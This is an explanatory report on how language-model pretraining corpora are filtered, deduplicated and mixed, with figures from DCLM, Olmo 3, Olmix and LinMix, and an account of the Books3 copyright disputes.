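The Reddit explanations are high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where people explain things in simple terms. Using these examples favors pages that read like a clear answer to a question, whereas the examples OpenAI chose for GPT-3, approximated in the fourth row, favor pages that read like an encyclopedia, a book or a popular link. Switching from the GPT-3 examples to these raised the CORE score by 3.5 points.

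Some of that gain may come from a similarity in style between the training text and the tests, many of which ask questions. When Li and colleagues deleted passages that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag (a sentence-completion test) and trained again, scores rose slightly. The model had therefore not simply memorised the tests, but it could still have benefited from the similar style. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of little use for picking good training text.

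The score also measures quality only relative to other pages. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cut-off of 0.01811 for DCLM-Baseline, the corpus Li and colleagues built this way. The classifier therefore gave a page that just passed less than a 2% chance of belonging with the positive examples. Such a page counted as high quality only because it scored higher than about nine in ten pages.

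Li and colleagues compared fastText with six other quality filters on smaller models. Filtering by asking a language model whether each page was useful gave a CORE score of 28.6, against 30.2 for fastText. Keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure based on links, gave 26.1, worse than the 27.5 without a quality filter. This fits Ostendorff's finding that link centrality is a poor guide to useful training text.

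The choice of quality filter also affects whose writing and which subjects stay in a corpus. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Suchin Gururangan and others of a filter like GPT-3's, whose scores correlated with wealthier postcodes but not with factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Longpre and colleagues' own measurements showed that a classifier trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia and books gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic papers and code. Filtering a crawl this way removes specialist pages, which is one reason to add specialist sources separately.

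Two classifiers can also produce quite different corpora from the same crawl. After 280 billion tokens of training, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3% on MMLU and one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8%. The DCLM team ran this comparison with a training recipe it had developed for its own data. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. They report that FineWeb-Edu preserved or improved accuracy on science questions, but that strict educational filtering could make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

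### Adding hand-picked sources to well-filtered crawl

Li and colleagues then ran the experiment that the earlier studies had left out. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on each of four versions of the crawl, from lightly to heavily filtered. They trained a second set on 67% crawl and 33% Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub code.

| Crawl text | CORE, crawl only | CORE, with hand-picked sources | Change |
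|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's crawl | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The better the crawl, the less the hand-picked sources helped, and with the best crawl they did harm. The average over all 53 tests showed the same pattern. This is the strongest result in favour of filtered crawl. It also explains the earlier disagreement, because hand-picked sources did help when the crawl was poor, as it was for the builders of GPT-3 and the Pile.

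The test covers only one mixture, which probably doesn't match the one it was meant to copy. Li and colleagues say they used the ratios from LLaMA and RedPajama. LLaMA's mixture was 67% Common Crawl, but another 15% was C4, which is also web crawl, and the five hand-picked sources made up only 18%. If the reported 33% share of hand-picked text is exact, these models were trained on nearly twice LLaMA's share. A loss at 33% doesn't show that there would be one at 5%, or that each of the five sources was harmful. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't explore how much scores vary between identical runs.

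Li and colleagues thought the crawl fell short on programming and mathematics, so for their final model they combined 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with StarCoder, a code dataset, and Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text. They also raised the share of mathematics to 30% for the last part of the main training run. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which needed 6.6 times as much computation. They still described their model as less competitive on code and mathematics.

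### Olmo 3's web pipeline in numbers

AI2 followed DCLM's method for the web portion of Olmo 3 and published how many documents each stage removed. It started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, dated mid-2013 to December 2024.

| Stage | Documents left (billion) | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 252.6 | 100% |
| After rules of thumb and the English filter | 38.8 | 15.4% |
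| After removing exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |

The simplest rules removed the most documents. Limits on length removed 103.4 billion, and limits on symbols and on text with too few letters removed another 56.5 billion. Rules against repetition within a document removed 32.1 billion. The English filter removed only 6.2 billion, whereas RefinedWeb's builders discarded about half of their documents at the corresponding step. AI2 ran its English filter after most of the other rules, which had probably already removed many of the pages in other languages, so the small count doesn't show that the crawl was almost all English. The count for each step depends on the order of the steps, so a record needs to give both.

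The published counts do not quite add up. The seven filtering steps removed 216.9 billion of the original 252.6 billion documents, which would leave 35.7 billion, not the reported 38.7 or 38.8 billion. The percentages that Ettinger and colleagues print beside the counts fit a starting total of about 255.6 billion, so the starting figure probably has one wrong digit. The error makes little difference to the result, and an outsider could find it only because AI2 published every step.

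Exact copies made up two-thirds of the documents left after filtering. AI2 first removed copies within each snapshot (24% of the documents), then copies across snapshots (another 43%). Much of the second group must be pages that Common Crawl captured again, unchanged, in a later month.

For near-copies, AI2 split the documents into 32 parts and used MinHash to find likely matches within each part. It then checked them by Jaccard similarity,

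J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of three-token sequences in two documents. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing, and AI2 was looking for pairs at about 0.8 or above. Near-copies that landed in different parts never met, so some will have survived. The last stage looked for passages of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once, such as page footers, and kept at least one copy of each. It removed 14% of the text but hardly any whole documents.

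The rule-based filtering took about 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost roughly $11,300, which is very little for a pool that ended up with 8.14 trillion tokens. This low cost helps explain why builders prefer improving a crawl pipeline to negotiating for collections.

AI2 deduplicated the pages before scoring them for quality. It sorted them into 24 topics and trained a fastText classifier on DCLM's positive examples plus two sets of chatbot conversations, one of them a million logged exchanges with ChatGPT. It then ranked the pages within each topic and divided them into 20 equal groups. DCLM had kept only the top 10% of pages, whereas AI2 left out the weakest groups and repeated the strongest up to seven times. Ettinger and colleagues had kept model-written text out of the main stage of training, but such text in the classifier's training data still influenced which human-written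 pages they included and how often.

The final mixture used 4.51 trillion tokens from 3.15 billion of these web documents, about one in 80 of the original documents.

### How much web text recent recipes use

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) lists the data mixtures for three recent open models. The table adds OPEN-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn describes in *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). All figures are for the main stage of pretraining.

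| Model | Web | Code | Mathematics | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin (Stanford) | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | none |
| OPEN-1B (Gensyn) | 80.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | none |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 79.8% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Olmo 3 (AI2) | 76.9% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 12.6% |

The Olmo 3 row comes from a sample mixture of about 150 billion tokens that AI2 released for experiments. The web share was 76.1% in the mixture AI2 used to train the model. The web shares are also slightly low because some crawled pages are counted as mathematics. Olmo 3's mathematics includes FineMath, a set of mathematical pages from Common Crawl, which would add another 2.6 points. OPEN-1B's mathematics comes from Proof-Pile-2, and a little over a quarter of that is web pages.

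These shares are not much higher than the 82% of GPT-3 and LLaMA, but the rest of the mixture has changed. Books were 16% of GPT-3's mixture, and Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has no book source. Wikipedia fell from 3% to 0.04%. Code, mathematics and, in Olmo 3, academic PDFs have largely replaced them. Web crawls supply these kinds of text poorly or in damaged form. The open developers have mostly stopped adding general prose hand-picked for quality, but they still add other kinds of text.

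Not all developers with more money have dropped books. Microsoft AI takes over half of its pretraining tokens from GitHub and still acquires books and journals from publishers. The open recipes may have dropped books partly because of the legal risk, so their choice does not prove that books no longer help. Nobody has published a test that adds only books, in small amounts, to crawl as well filtered as DCLM-Baseline.

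### Pages that arrive twice

Many corpora are now drawn from the same crawl, so two sources with different names can contain the same pages, as in OPEN-1B. Gensyn released OPEN-1B's full dataset and designed its training so that anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches exactly.

| Source | Tokens (billion) | Documents (million) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 300.5 | 240.0 | 66.7% |
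| FineWeb-Edu | 59.8 | 59.5 | 13.3% |
| The Stack v2 (code) | 54.2 | 27.4 | 12.0% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (mathematics and science) | 36.0 | 5.3 | 8.0% |

DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu both come from Common Crawl. Their builders had deduplicated each one internally, but Donaghy and colleagues did not compare the two with each other, and they state that near-duplicate overlap remains. They also write that "no document is seen twice during training", because the run reads 400 billion of the 450.5 billion tokens, or 0.89 passes over each source. This is true of the entries within each source, but a web page with an entry in both can still be read twice.

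The amount of repeated text depends on how much of each corpus a builder takes. OPEN-1B uses about 8% of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens. If every page in FineWeb-Edu were also in DCLM-Baseline, and Gensyn drew its samples at random, about 8% of the FineWeb-Edu pages in the mixture would appear twice, and the repeated text would be about 1% of all tokens. The true figure is probably lower, unless the two samples happened to come from the same months of the crawl. A builder who used both corpora whole would have 5.1 trillion tokens, and in the worst case a quarter of them would be repeats.

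Repeating pages in training data isn't always harmful. Meta found that mixing differently cleaned versions of Common Crawl improved LLaMA, and AI2 repeats its best pages on purpose. Pages that pass two quality filters are likely to be good by both definitions, so training on them twice may even help a small model. Repetition harms larger models more easily. Penedo and colleagues cite research in which about a hundred copies of a passage harmed a model with 1 billion parameters, while even a few copies could do disproportionate harm at 175 billion parameters.

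Unplanned overlap also makes the provenance record misleading. The weights of 66.7% and 13.3% look like shares of separate text, but shared pages count towards both, so the table doesn't show how often the model trained on them. If a site's owner asks for a page to be removed, deleting it from one source leaves the copy in the other. RefinedWeb avoids this problem for Wikipedia and arXiv by excluding those sites by URL. That works less well between two general crawl corpora, because the same article may appear at several URLs. Two extraction tools may also produce slightly different text for the same page, so a search for exact copies can miss it. The builder would have to run near-duplicate detection across all the sources together and record which source kept the page.

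## 2023 to 2026: setting the proportions by experiment

DeepMind's seven trials for MassiveText were the only published test behind any of the hand-set mixtures. Since 2023, researchers have used many small training runs to calculate the mixture. AI2 did this for Olmo 3 and published its pools, its weights and most of its trials.

### The problem

Suppose a builder plans to train a model on R tokens and judge it on n tests. Let fᵢ(p) be the bits per byte the finished model needs on test i if it trains on mixture p. The builder wants the mixture that minimises the average,

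F(p) = (f₁(p) + … + fₙ(p)) / n.

Finding F exactly for a single mixture takes a full training run. With 24 domains and weights in steps of 5%, there are about 960 billion possible mixtures, so every practical method replaces F with something that takes less compute.

The replacement that needs the least compute is a fixed rule. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes temperature sampling, a rule common in multilingual corpora. It raises each domain's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the small language's weight to 9%, and the 3.33 that Google used for its multilingual model mT5 raises it to 20%. Such rules take almost no compute and are hard to beat by much, but no single temperature suits every corpus,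 and a high one can repeat a tiny domain dozens of times during training.

### DoReMi

DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the weights while a small model trains. It starts with a small reference model trained on the corpus's existing mixture. It then trains a proxy model of the same size and repeatedly compares the two:

excess loss on domain i = proxy's loss on domain i − reference model's loss on domain i.

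A domain's weight rises when its excess loss is high, so the proxy trains more on the domains where it is furthest behind. Using raw loss instead would waste tokens on text such as lists of serial numbers, which stays hard to predict no matter how much of it a model trains on. The weights, averaged over the proxy's training run, become the mixture for the full-size model. Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 280 million parameters to set the Pile's weights for a model with 8 billion, which scored 6.5 points higher on downstream tests than one trained with EleutherAI's weights.

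DoReMi needs only two small runs and no benchmarks. However, it derives its weights from a single training trajectory, and *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that found weaknesses in how DoReMi updates them. Most later work, including *Olmix*, instead trains many proxy models, each on a fixed mixture.

### Many small models and a regression

RegMix, which Qian Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, made a three-step procedure popular:

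1. Draw many random mixtures, train a small proxy model on each, and test all the proxies. Researchers call this set of proxies a swarm.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a proxy's test results from its mixture weights.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted result and train the full-size model on it.

Builders have carried out the steps very differently, as the settings that Chen and colleagues collected show:

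| Method | Proxy size (parameters) | Proxy runs | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 1 million | 512 for 17 domains | Decision trees |
| Data Mixing Laws | 70 to 410 million | 20 for 7 domains | Log-linear |
| Olmix | 30 million | 3(m + 1) for m domains | Log-linear, one per test |

The log-linear form comes from Data Mixing Laws, a method by Jiasheng Ye and colleagues. In the version that Chen and colleagues prefer, the predicted loss on test i is

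cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ).

The constant cᵢ is the loss that remains whatever the mixture, and the coefficient Aᵢⱼ describes how domain j affects test i. Moving a share δ of the tokens from domain a to domain b multiplies the loss above cᵢ by exp(δ(Aᵢᵦ − Aᵢₐ)), where Aᵢₐ and Aᵢᵦ are the two domains' coefficients. If b's coefficient is lower by 2, moving 10% of the tokens cuts the loss above cᵢ by 18%, and moving another 10% cuts it by a further 15% of the original amount.

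For any single test, this formula predicts the best result from training only on the domain with the lowest coefficient. The calculation gives a varied mixture only because the tests favour different domains or because the builder limits how much of each domain the model is trained on, so the mixture depends heavily on the choice of tests and limits.

### What Olmix found about the method

Chen and colleagues, most of them at AI2, developed Olmix for Olmo 3. They worked mostly with the 24 topics of DCLM-Baseline and checked each setting by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

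To find out how small a proxy can be, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the two sizes ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means both sizes put the mixtures in the same order. The correlation was about 0.89 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. The result for the smallest proxies seems to contradict RegMix, but they found that RegMix's public code actually builds proxies closer to 15 million parameters.

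Chen and colleagues then varied the number of runs for 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. With m domains, the log-linear formula has m + 1 unknowns for each test, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. With 3(m + 1) runs or more, the proposed mixture was almost as good as the best one they found, at all four domain counts. For 24 domains, that is 75 runs, or about three per domain. Earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs needed would grow with the square of m. Chen and colleagues measured the error against the best mixture in their sweep, so they would have missed a better mixture that was far from all their runs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give a more cautious rule of about five runs per domain.

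The number of runs also helps explain why earlier teams each recommended a different regression. The log-linear form predicted unseen mixtures best with about 75 or more runs, but another formula did better with 25, and RegMix's decision trees needed more than 118.

When Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models, adding a penalty for departing from the natural distribution produced a better model than using the mixture with the best predicted score, which an exact solver found easily. This is a familiar problem with optimising a noisy prediction, because the solver selects mixtures whose scores the regression has overestimated. The penalty keeps the solver away from extreme mixtures, where such errors are largest.

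Finally, Olmix limits repetition. No domain may take more than k passes, which in terms of the weights means

pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R,

where Nⱼ is the size of the domain's pool. Chen and colleagues used k = 4. They got the best results by letting the proxies train on mixtures that broke the limit and applying it only in the last step, probably because the regression then had a wider range of mixtures to learn from. When they restricted the proxies as well, the loss rose from 0.765 to 0.786 bits per byte.

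### The gain, and how to keep it when sources change

The experiments described so far assume a fixed list of domains, but builders keep adding sources, dropping them and cleaning them differently. Recomputing the whole mixture after each change requires a new swarm. Chen and colleagues instead freeze the proportions among the domains that haven't changed and treat those domains as one.

Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the builder adds a fourth. The builder only needs new experiments to choose how to split the tokens between the old mixture and the new domain. If the chosen split is 0.4 for the old mixture and 0.6 for the new domain, the final weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Removing a domain requires no new runs, because the builder only has to rescale the remaining weights.

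Keeping the old proportions when adding a new domain works badly if the new domain overlaps with an old one. After AI2 added code from Stack-Edu, the best weight for web pages about software development changed sharply, while the other web topics kept roughly their old proportions. Recomputing the weight for that one topic along with the code removed most of the error.

Chen and colleagues tested reuse on five successive changes that took the corpus from 24 domains to 64. The gains below are reductions in average bits per byte compared with the natural distribution, assuming a final run of one trillion tokens.

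| Method | Total proxy runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse old weights, but recompute closely related domains | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reuse all unchanged weights | 216 | 11.6% |
| Recompute everything with the fewest possible runs | 267 | 10.8% |

The 11.6% gain is a real saving in training time, as the best mixture from the second row matched the natural distribution's final score in about a third of the steps. But the gain depends on the length of the final run. At six trillion tokens, close to Olmo 3's actual budget, the gain from reusing all unchanged weights falls to 6.9%, because the small, useful domains reach the limit of four passes sooner. The comparison is also with the natural distribution, which none of the builders who set weights by hand had used. The study included no model trained on a sensible hand-set mixture, so the gain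 over an experienced builder's judgement is unknown and probably smaller.

The published weights also show that the experiments determine the mixture only loosely. In the fully recomputed mixture, FineMath has a weight of 13.6%, the largest share that four passes over its 34 billion tokens allow. Python code is also at its limit. PDFs about transport get 0.2% in that mixture but 6.9%, again the maximum, in the mixture that reused old weights. Across all 64 domains, the two mixtures allocate about 32% of the training tokens differently. Chen and colleagues report a much smaller distance between them, 0.067, but their table of weights does not support it. The two methods score almost the same on average, so many quite different mixtures must be about equally good, and a domain's weight is poor evidence of how useful its text is.

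### Olmo 3's mixture

AI2 set the proportions of Olmo 3's training data in three rounds, reusing earlier results in later ones. The first round covered the 24 web topics and the balance between sources, the second covered the programming languages within the code, and the third covered the topics of the PDFs, which were ready last. AI2 had not finished its own web pool by the first round, so it used DCLM-Baseline. The web proportions therefore rest on the assumption that results from one filtered crawl carry over to another.

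The table gives the pool and the mixture. The natural share and the passes are calculated from the token counts.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mixture (billion tokens) | Natural share | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Stack-Edu (code) | 137 | 409 | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| FineMath (mathematical web pages) | 34.1 | 152 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
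| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Code and mathematics take the largest increases, as they did in the Olmix experiments. FineMath's weight again looks like the result of a limit. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, and four passes over FineMath would make up 2.3% of the mixture. Wikipedia's weight fell. The hand-set mixtures of GPT-3, the Pile, MassiveText and LLaMA all gave it more than its natural share, but Olmo 3's mixture includes less than one full copy.

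Rebalancing the web topics towards science and software lowered the loss of models with 1 billion parameters by an average of 0.056 bits per byte over 54 tests. The largest drop was 0.209, but the loss rose on 13 tests, by at most 0.035. Rebalancing the code, mainly towards Python and away from Java and Markdown, slightly improved results on all but two of the coding tests.

### Repeating the best pages

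The mixture weights set how many tokens come from each web topic, but not which pages supply them. DCLM used a flat filter, so the pages it kept all appear equally often in the training data. AI2 repeats the best pages, a method it calls quality-aware upsampling.

Each topic has its own curve. If x is a page's position in the quality ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the curve f(x) gives the number of times the model should read pages at that position:

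f(x) = 0 for x below 0.4, and C(x − 0.4)ᵖ · exp(λ(x − 0.4)) above it.

Here p is an exponent, not a mixture weight. AI2 chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that the curve's average height gave the number of tokens the mixture called for, and so that the best of the topic's 20 quality groups averaged at most seven copies.

The simplest curve of this kind is a straight line, with p = 1 and λ = 0. If a topic's weight requires an average of 0.55 passes, as for Olmo 3's web text as a whole, C is about 3.06. Training then omits the worst 40% of pages, uses about 60% of the pages at position 0.6, and uses the top 5% about 1.8 times each. A steeper curve would repeat the best pages more and drop more of the middle.

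Ettinger and colleagues compared the curve with flat filters on 1-billion-parameter models, adjusting the repetition to match a full run of 4.51 trillion web tokens. The scores are in bits per byte.

| Selection | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, read 1.1 times | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, read 1.8 times | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, read 5.6 times | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
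| Top 5%, read 11.1 times | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Upsampling did best on all three kinds of test. In mathematics and code, its lead over the best flat filter was much larger than the differences among the flat filters. In question answering, it was about the same size as those differences. Training with a flat filter either uses mediocre pages as often as the best ones or repeats a small set too many times, while upsampling avoids both problems. In a separate comparison, AI2 found that topic weights helped more with mathematics and quality scores more with code, and that combining them beat either alone on all three kinds of test.

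### Why small experiments mislead

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, up to about four passes over a dataset were as good as fresh text, and that further passes added less and less. Olmix's limit of four passes follows from this result, but its proxies train on too little text to test it. A proxy that gives FineMath 13.6% of its three billion training tokens reads about 1% of FineMath once. At the same share, the full-size model, with a budget of one trillion tokens, would read all of it four times. The limit accounts for this repetition only roughly, since it treats the fourth pass as equal to the first and forbids a fifth.

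Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how much damage the difference does. They mixed a small, clean source with FineWeb, which was large enough never to repeat. In the main experiment, the small source was WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, and the target run was 3.74 billion tokens long. They varied the proportions in steps of 5% and scored each mixture by the model's loss on held-out WikiText.

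For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture at full length was 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText, so the model read WikiText nearly five times. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture was WikiText alone. This made sense for the short run because it read WikiText only twice, but the same mixture at full length would repeat it 32 times. The FineWeb share predicted from the short run was therefore 0 instead of 85%.

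The remedy is to shrink the small source along with the run. Let T be the length of the full run, h the weight of the small source and n its size. If a builder keeps 1/S of every source's documents and trains on T/S tokens, the number of passes over the small source is

(T/S × h) / (n/S) = T × h / n,

which is the number in the full run. With S = 16, the short run predicted a mixture within 0.10 of the best one. When biomedical abstracts replaced WikiText, the error fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

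The gap between 0.85 and 0.10 depends partly on what the builder copies from the small run. Copying the two passes instead of the percentage would have given WikiText about 6% of the full run, an error of only 0.09. For a model with 124 million parameters, the same approach would give an error of about 0.29, compared with 0.20 for subsampling. The result is therefore best read as evidence against copying percentages, and subsampling is one good alternative.

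Subsampling did worse than the ordinary method for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, and a sixteenth of WikiText is only seven million tokens, too little to learn from. This is a concern for Olmix, whose proxies are the same size. For the largest model, fitting a line to the best number of passes at each run length also did better than subsampling once there were three or four lengths. However, a single run at each length adds up to 44% of the tokens in the target run for three lengths and 94% for four, compared with 6% for one subsampled run. A real search uses several times as many tokens with either method, because it has to try several mixtures at each length.

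Zhou and colleagues tested each mixture with a single training run of at most 3.8 billion tokens. They judged the mixtures only by loss on the small, clean source, so the best mixture for other purposes could contain less of that source. AI2 had repeated data as often as in the full run when it tested its upsampling curves, but no published method for choosing weights includes the number of passes over the data as an input.

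### LinMix

Olmix and RegMix draw their random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which can be set to produce mixtures near the natural one. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) argue in *LinMix* that this is a poor experimental design. If all the proxy models train on nearly the same mixture, their scores hardly differ, and the regression has little variation to fit.

LinMix instead uses extreme mixtures. It puts the domains in random order and gives each one its maximum weight until the weights add up to one. With limits of 0.5 for domain A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, the order B, A, C gives B 0.4, A 0.5 and C the remaining 0.1. The next proxy uses the reverse order, so C gets 0.3, A 0.5 and B 0.2. Because most domains are either at their limit or absent, each one's effect is easier to detect, and a plain linear regression is enough to estimate it. The final mixture fills the domains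 to their limits in order of estimated value.

The choice of design made little difference to how well the regressions fitted for 24 web topics, but a great deal for 288 domains, made by dividing the topics by format as well. The usual Dirichlet settings could not produce mixtures within the limits. After Baniecki and colleagues tuned them, the mixtures clustered so tightly around the natural one that the proxies' scores on HellaSwag varied only a fifth as much as LinMix's. With 1,024 proxies, no regression on the Dirichlet mixtures had a rank correlation above 0.39 with the measured scores. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on LinMix's mixtures were on average 11% more accurate than those trained on the best rival's.

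In experiments with code and mathematics added, LinMix's relative gains reached 46% on the programming test MBPP and 14% on the mathematics test GSM8K. A relative gain can look large when both scores are low, as they often are for small models on code. The researchers had also optimised the mixtures on training questions from those same benchmarks, then scored the models on separate questions. The gains therefore show that the method can raise scores on the benchmarks it targets, but they are weak evidence of improvement in other abilities. LinMix also sets its limits so that no text repeats, which leaves open how well it would work where repetition matters.

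### What the experiments cost

The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, the 832 proxy runs for full recomputation in Olmix take about three-quarters as much computation as training a 1-billion-parameter test model on 100 billion tokens. Reusing weights cuts that fraction to about a fifth. LinMix's 1,024 proxies for 288 domains take nearly four times as much computation as training the model they were meant to improve.

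For a large model, the search takes little compute relative to pretraining. Olmix's 832 runs would take about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and about 0.04% of that used for the 32-billion-parameter version, so a gain of even 1% would easily outweigh them. But this gain depends on small proxies ranking mixtures in the same order as a model hundreds of times their size, and Chen and colleagues checked this only up to 1 billion parameters. The ranking may not hold at larger sizes, because larger models gain less from repeated text, so the best weight for a small, clean source should fall as models grow. A builder could check by training two or three candidate mixtures at an intermediate size, which would take more compute than all 832 runs but still far less than the final run.

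### The choice of benchmarks

Every method in this section except DoReMi finds the best mixture for a particular list of tests, so the result depends partly on which tests are chosen. In DeepMind's seven trials in 2021, for example, more books helped on a test made from books. The later methods use more precise tools, and they fit the mixture more closely to their tests.

In LinMix, Baniecki and colleagues optimised the mixture of 24 web topics for HellaSwag, whose questions describe everyday scenes. The regression gave the maximum weight to health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content, a mixture poorly suited to a general-purpose model.

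AI2 deliberately produced the same effect. It used its proxies to calculate separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The scores are again in bits per byte.

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
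| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Olmo 3's mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture is the best on its own subject, and all four mixtures beat the natural distribution on every subject. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the weaker scores of Olmo 3's mixture to its serving several goals at once. That doesn't quite fit the table, because the mathematics mixture also beats Olmo 3's on question answering and is only 0.008 behind on code. Differences between single training runs and the way AI2 averaged the tests may each account for some of this.

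In the Olmix experiments, 17 of the 52 tests are translations of MBPP, a small set of programming problems, into different programming languages. Each translation counts as much as a whole reading-comprehension test, so MBPP makes up about a third of the average. This probably helps explain why the fully recomputed mixture raised the share of code from 2% to 19%. Counting the translations as one test would probably have given a different mixture, and the method gives no basis for deciding which way of counting is right.

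DoReMi uses the loss on the domains themselves instead of benchmarks, so its weights depend on how the builder chooses to divide the corpus. Splitting one source into five gives that source five chances to be the domain on which the proxy is furthest behind. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues lists poor transfer between objectives and validation sets, and the lack of any standard way to compare methods, among the field's main unsolved problems.

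To avoid tuning too closely to its tests, AI2 keeps four benchmarks out of its development decisions, one for each broad ability it wanted to improve. These can show whether a mixture is fitted to the quirks of particular tests, but they can't measure abilities that all the tests leave out. None of the 52 benchmarks measures whether a model can write a good paragraph, and literature was one of the topics whose weight shrank as Olmix allowed more repetition of the text that improves test scores.

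## 2023 to 2026: sources disputed in court or withdrawn

Experiments on mixtures depend on builders being able to reuse every source, which has become harder since 2023. Rights holders have forced copies offline, websites have stopped publishing open bulk dumps, and developers have deleted files. The same disputes also revealed data origins that developers had never documented. Many plaintiffs started from something a developer had published, such as a paper or a list of websites, so detailed records could make a developer easier to sue than vague ones would.

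### Books3

The origin of Books3, the largest book component of the Pile, was publicly documented. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* describes it as "all of bibliotik in plain .txt form", and Bibliotik was a private site whose members exchanged pirated ebooks. EleutherAI's paper on the Pile named the site, and Meta's paper on LLaMA named Books3. In July 2023 Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden cited the two papers together in a complaint against Meta. Eleven days later Meta published its paper on Llama 2, which attributes the training data only to "publicly available sources". The lawsuit came too late to explain that wording, but it gave every developer a reason to disclose less.

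Nobody had yet published a list of the books in Books3. Each one was a block of text with no label for title or author, so the journalist Alex Reisner wrote programs to find the ISBNs inside the files and look them up. In The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023), Reisner reported identifying more than 170,000 books among about 191,000 entries, including 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard and 90 books by a creationist pastor. EleutherAI gave Books3 one and a half passes, more than the web crawl got, but the selection was whatever the members of a piracy site had uploaded. According to *Revealed*, Shawn Presser, the independent developer who made Books3, wanted to give other developers "OpenAI-grade training data". Presser named it after OpenAI's undocumented Books1 and Books2.

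The Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, demanded the removal of Books3, and the main copy went offline in July 2023. Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* notes that copies had already spread online by then. Hugging Face now marks its copy as defunct. Gizmodo reported that EleutherAI had denied responsibility for the dataset. EleutherAI told The Atlantic that it was preparing a version of the Pile containing only licensed documents.

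Outsiders can also test for these books in models whose makers publish nothing about their data. *Cloze Encounters* gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models passages from 12,916 books, some in Books3 and some not, with a character's name blanked out. It used the uneven spread of publication years in the dataset to separate the effect of Books3 from the effect of fame. Models filled in the names more accurately for books in Books3, and the gap was wider for less popular titles, which makes sense because a model can learn a famous character's name from other web pages. But the test can't show which copy a model was trained on, and at least one developer had the same books from several places.

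### Anthropic's library

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup set out where the company's books had come from, which it had never published:

| When | Source | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Books3 | 196,640 |
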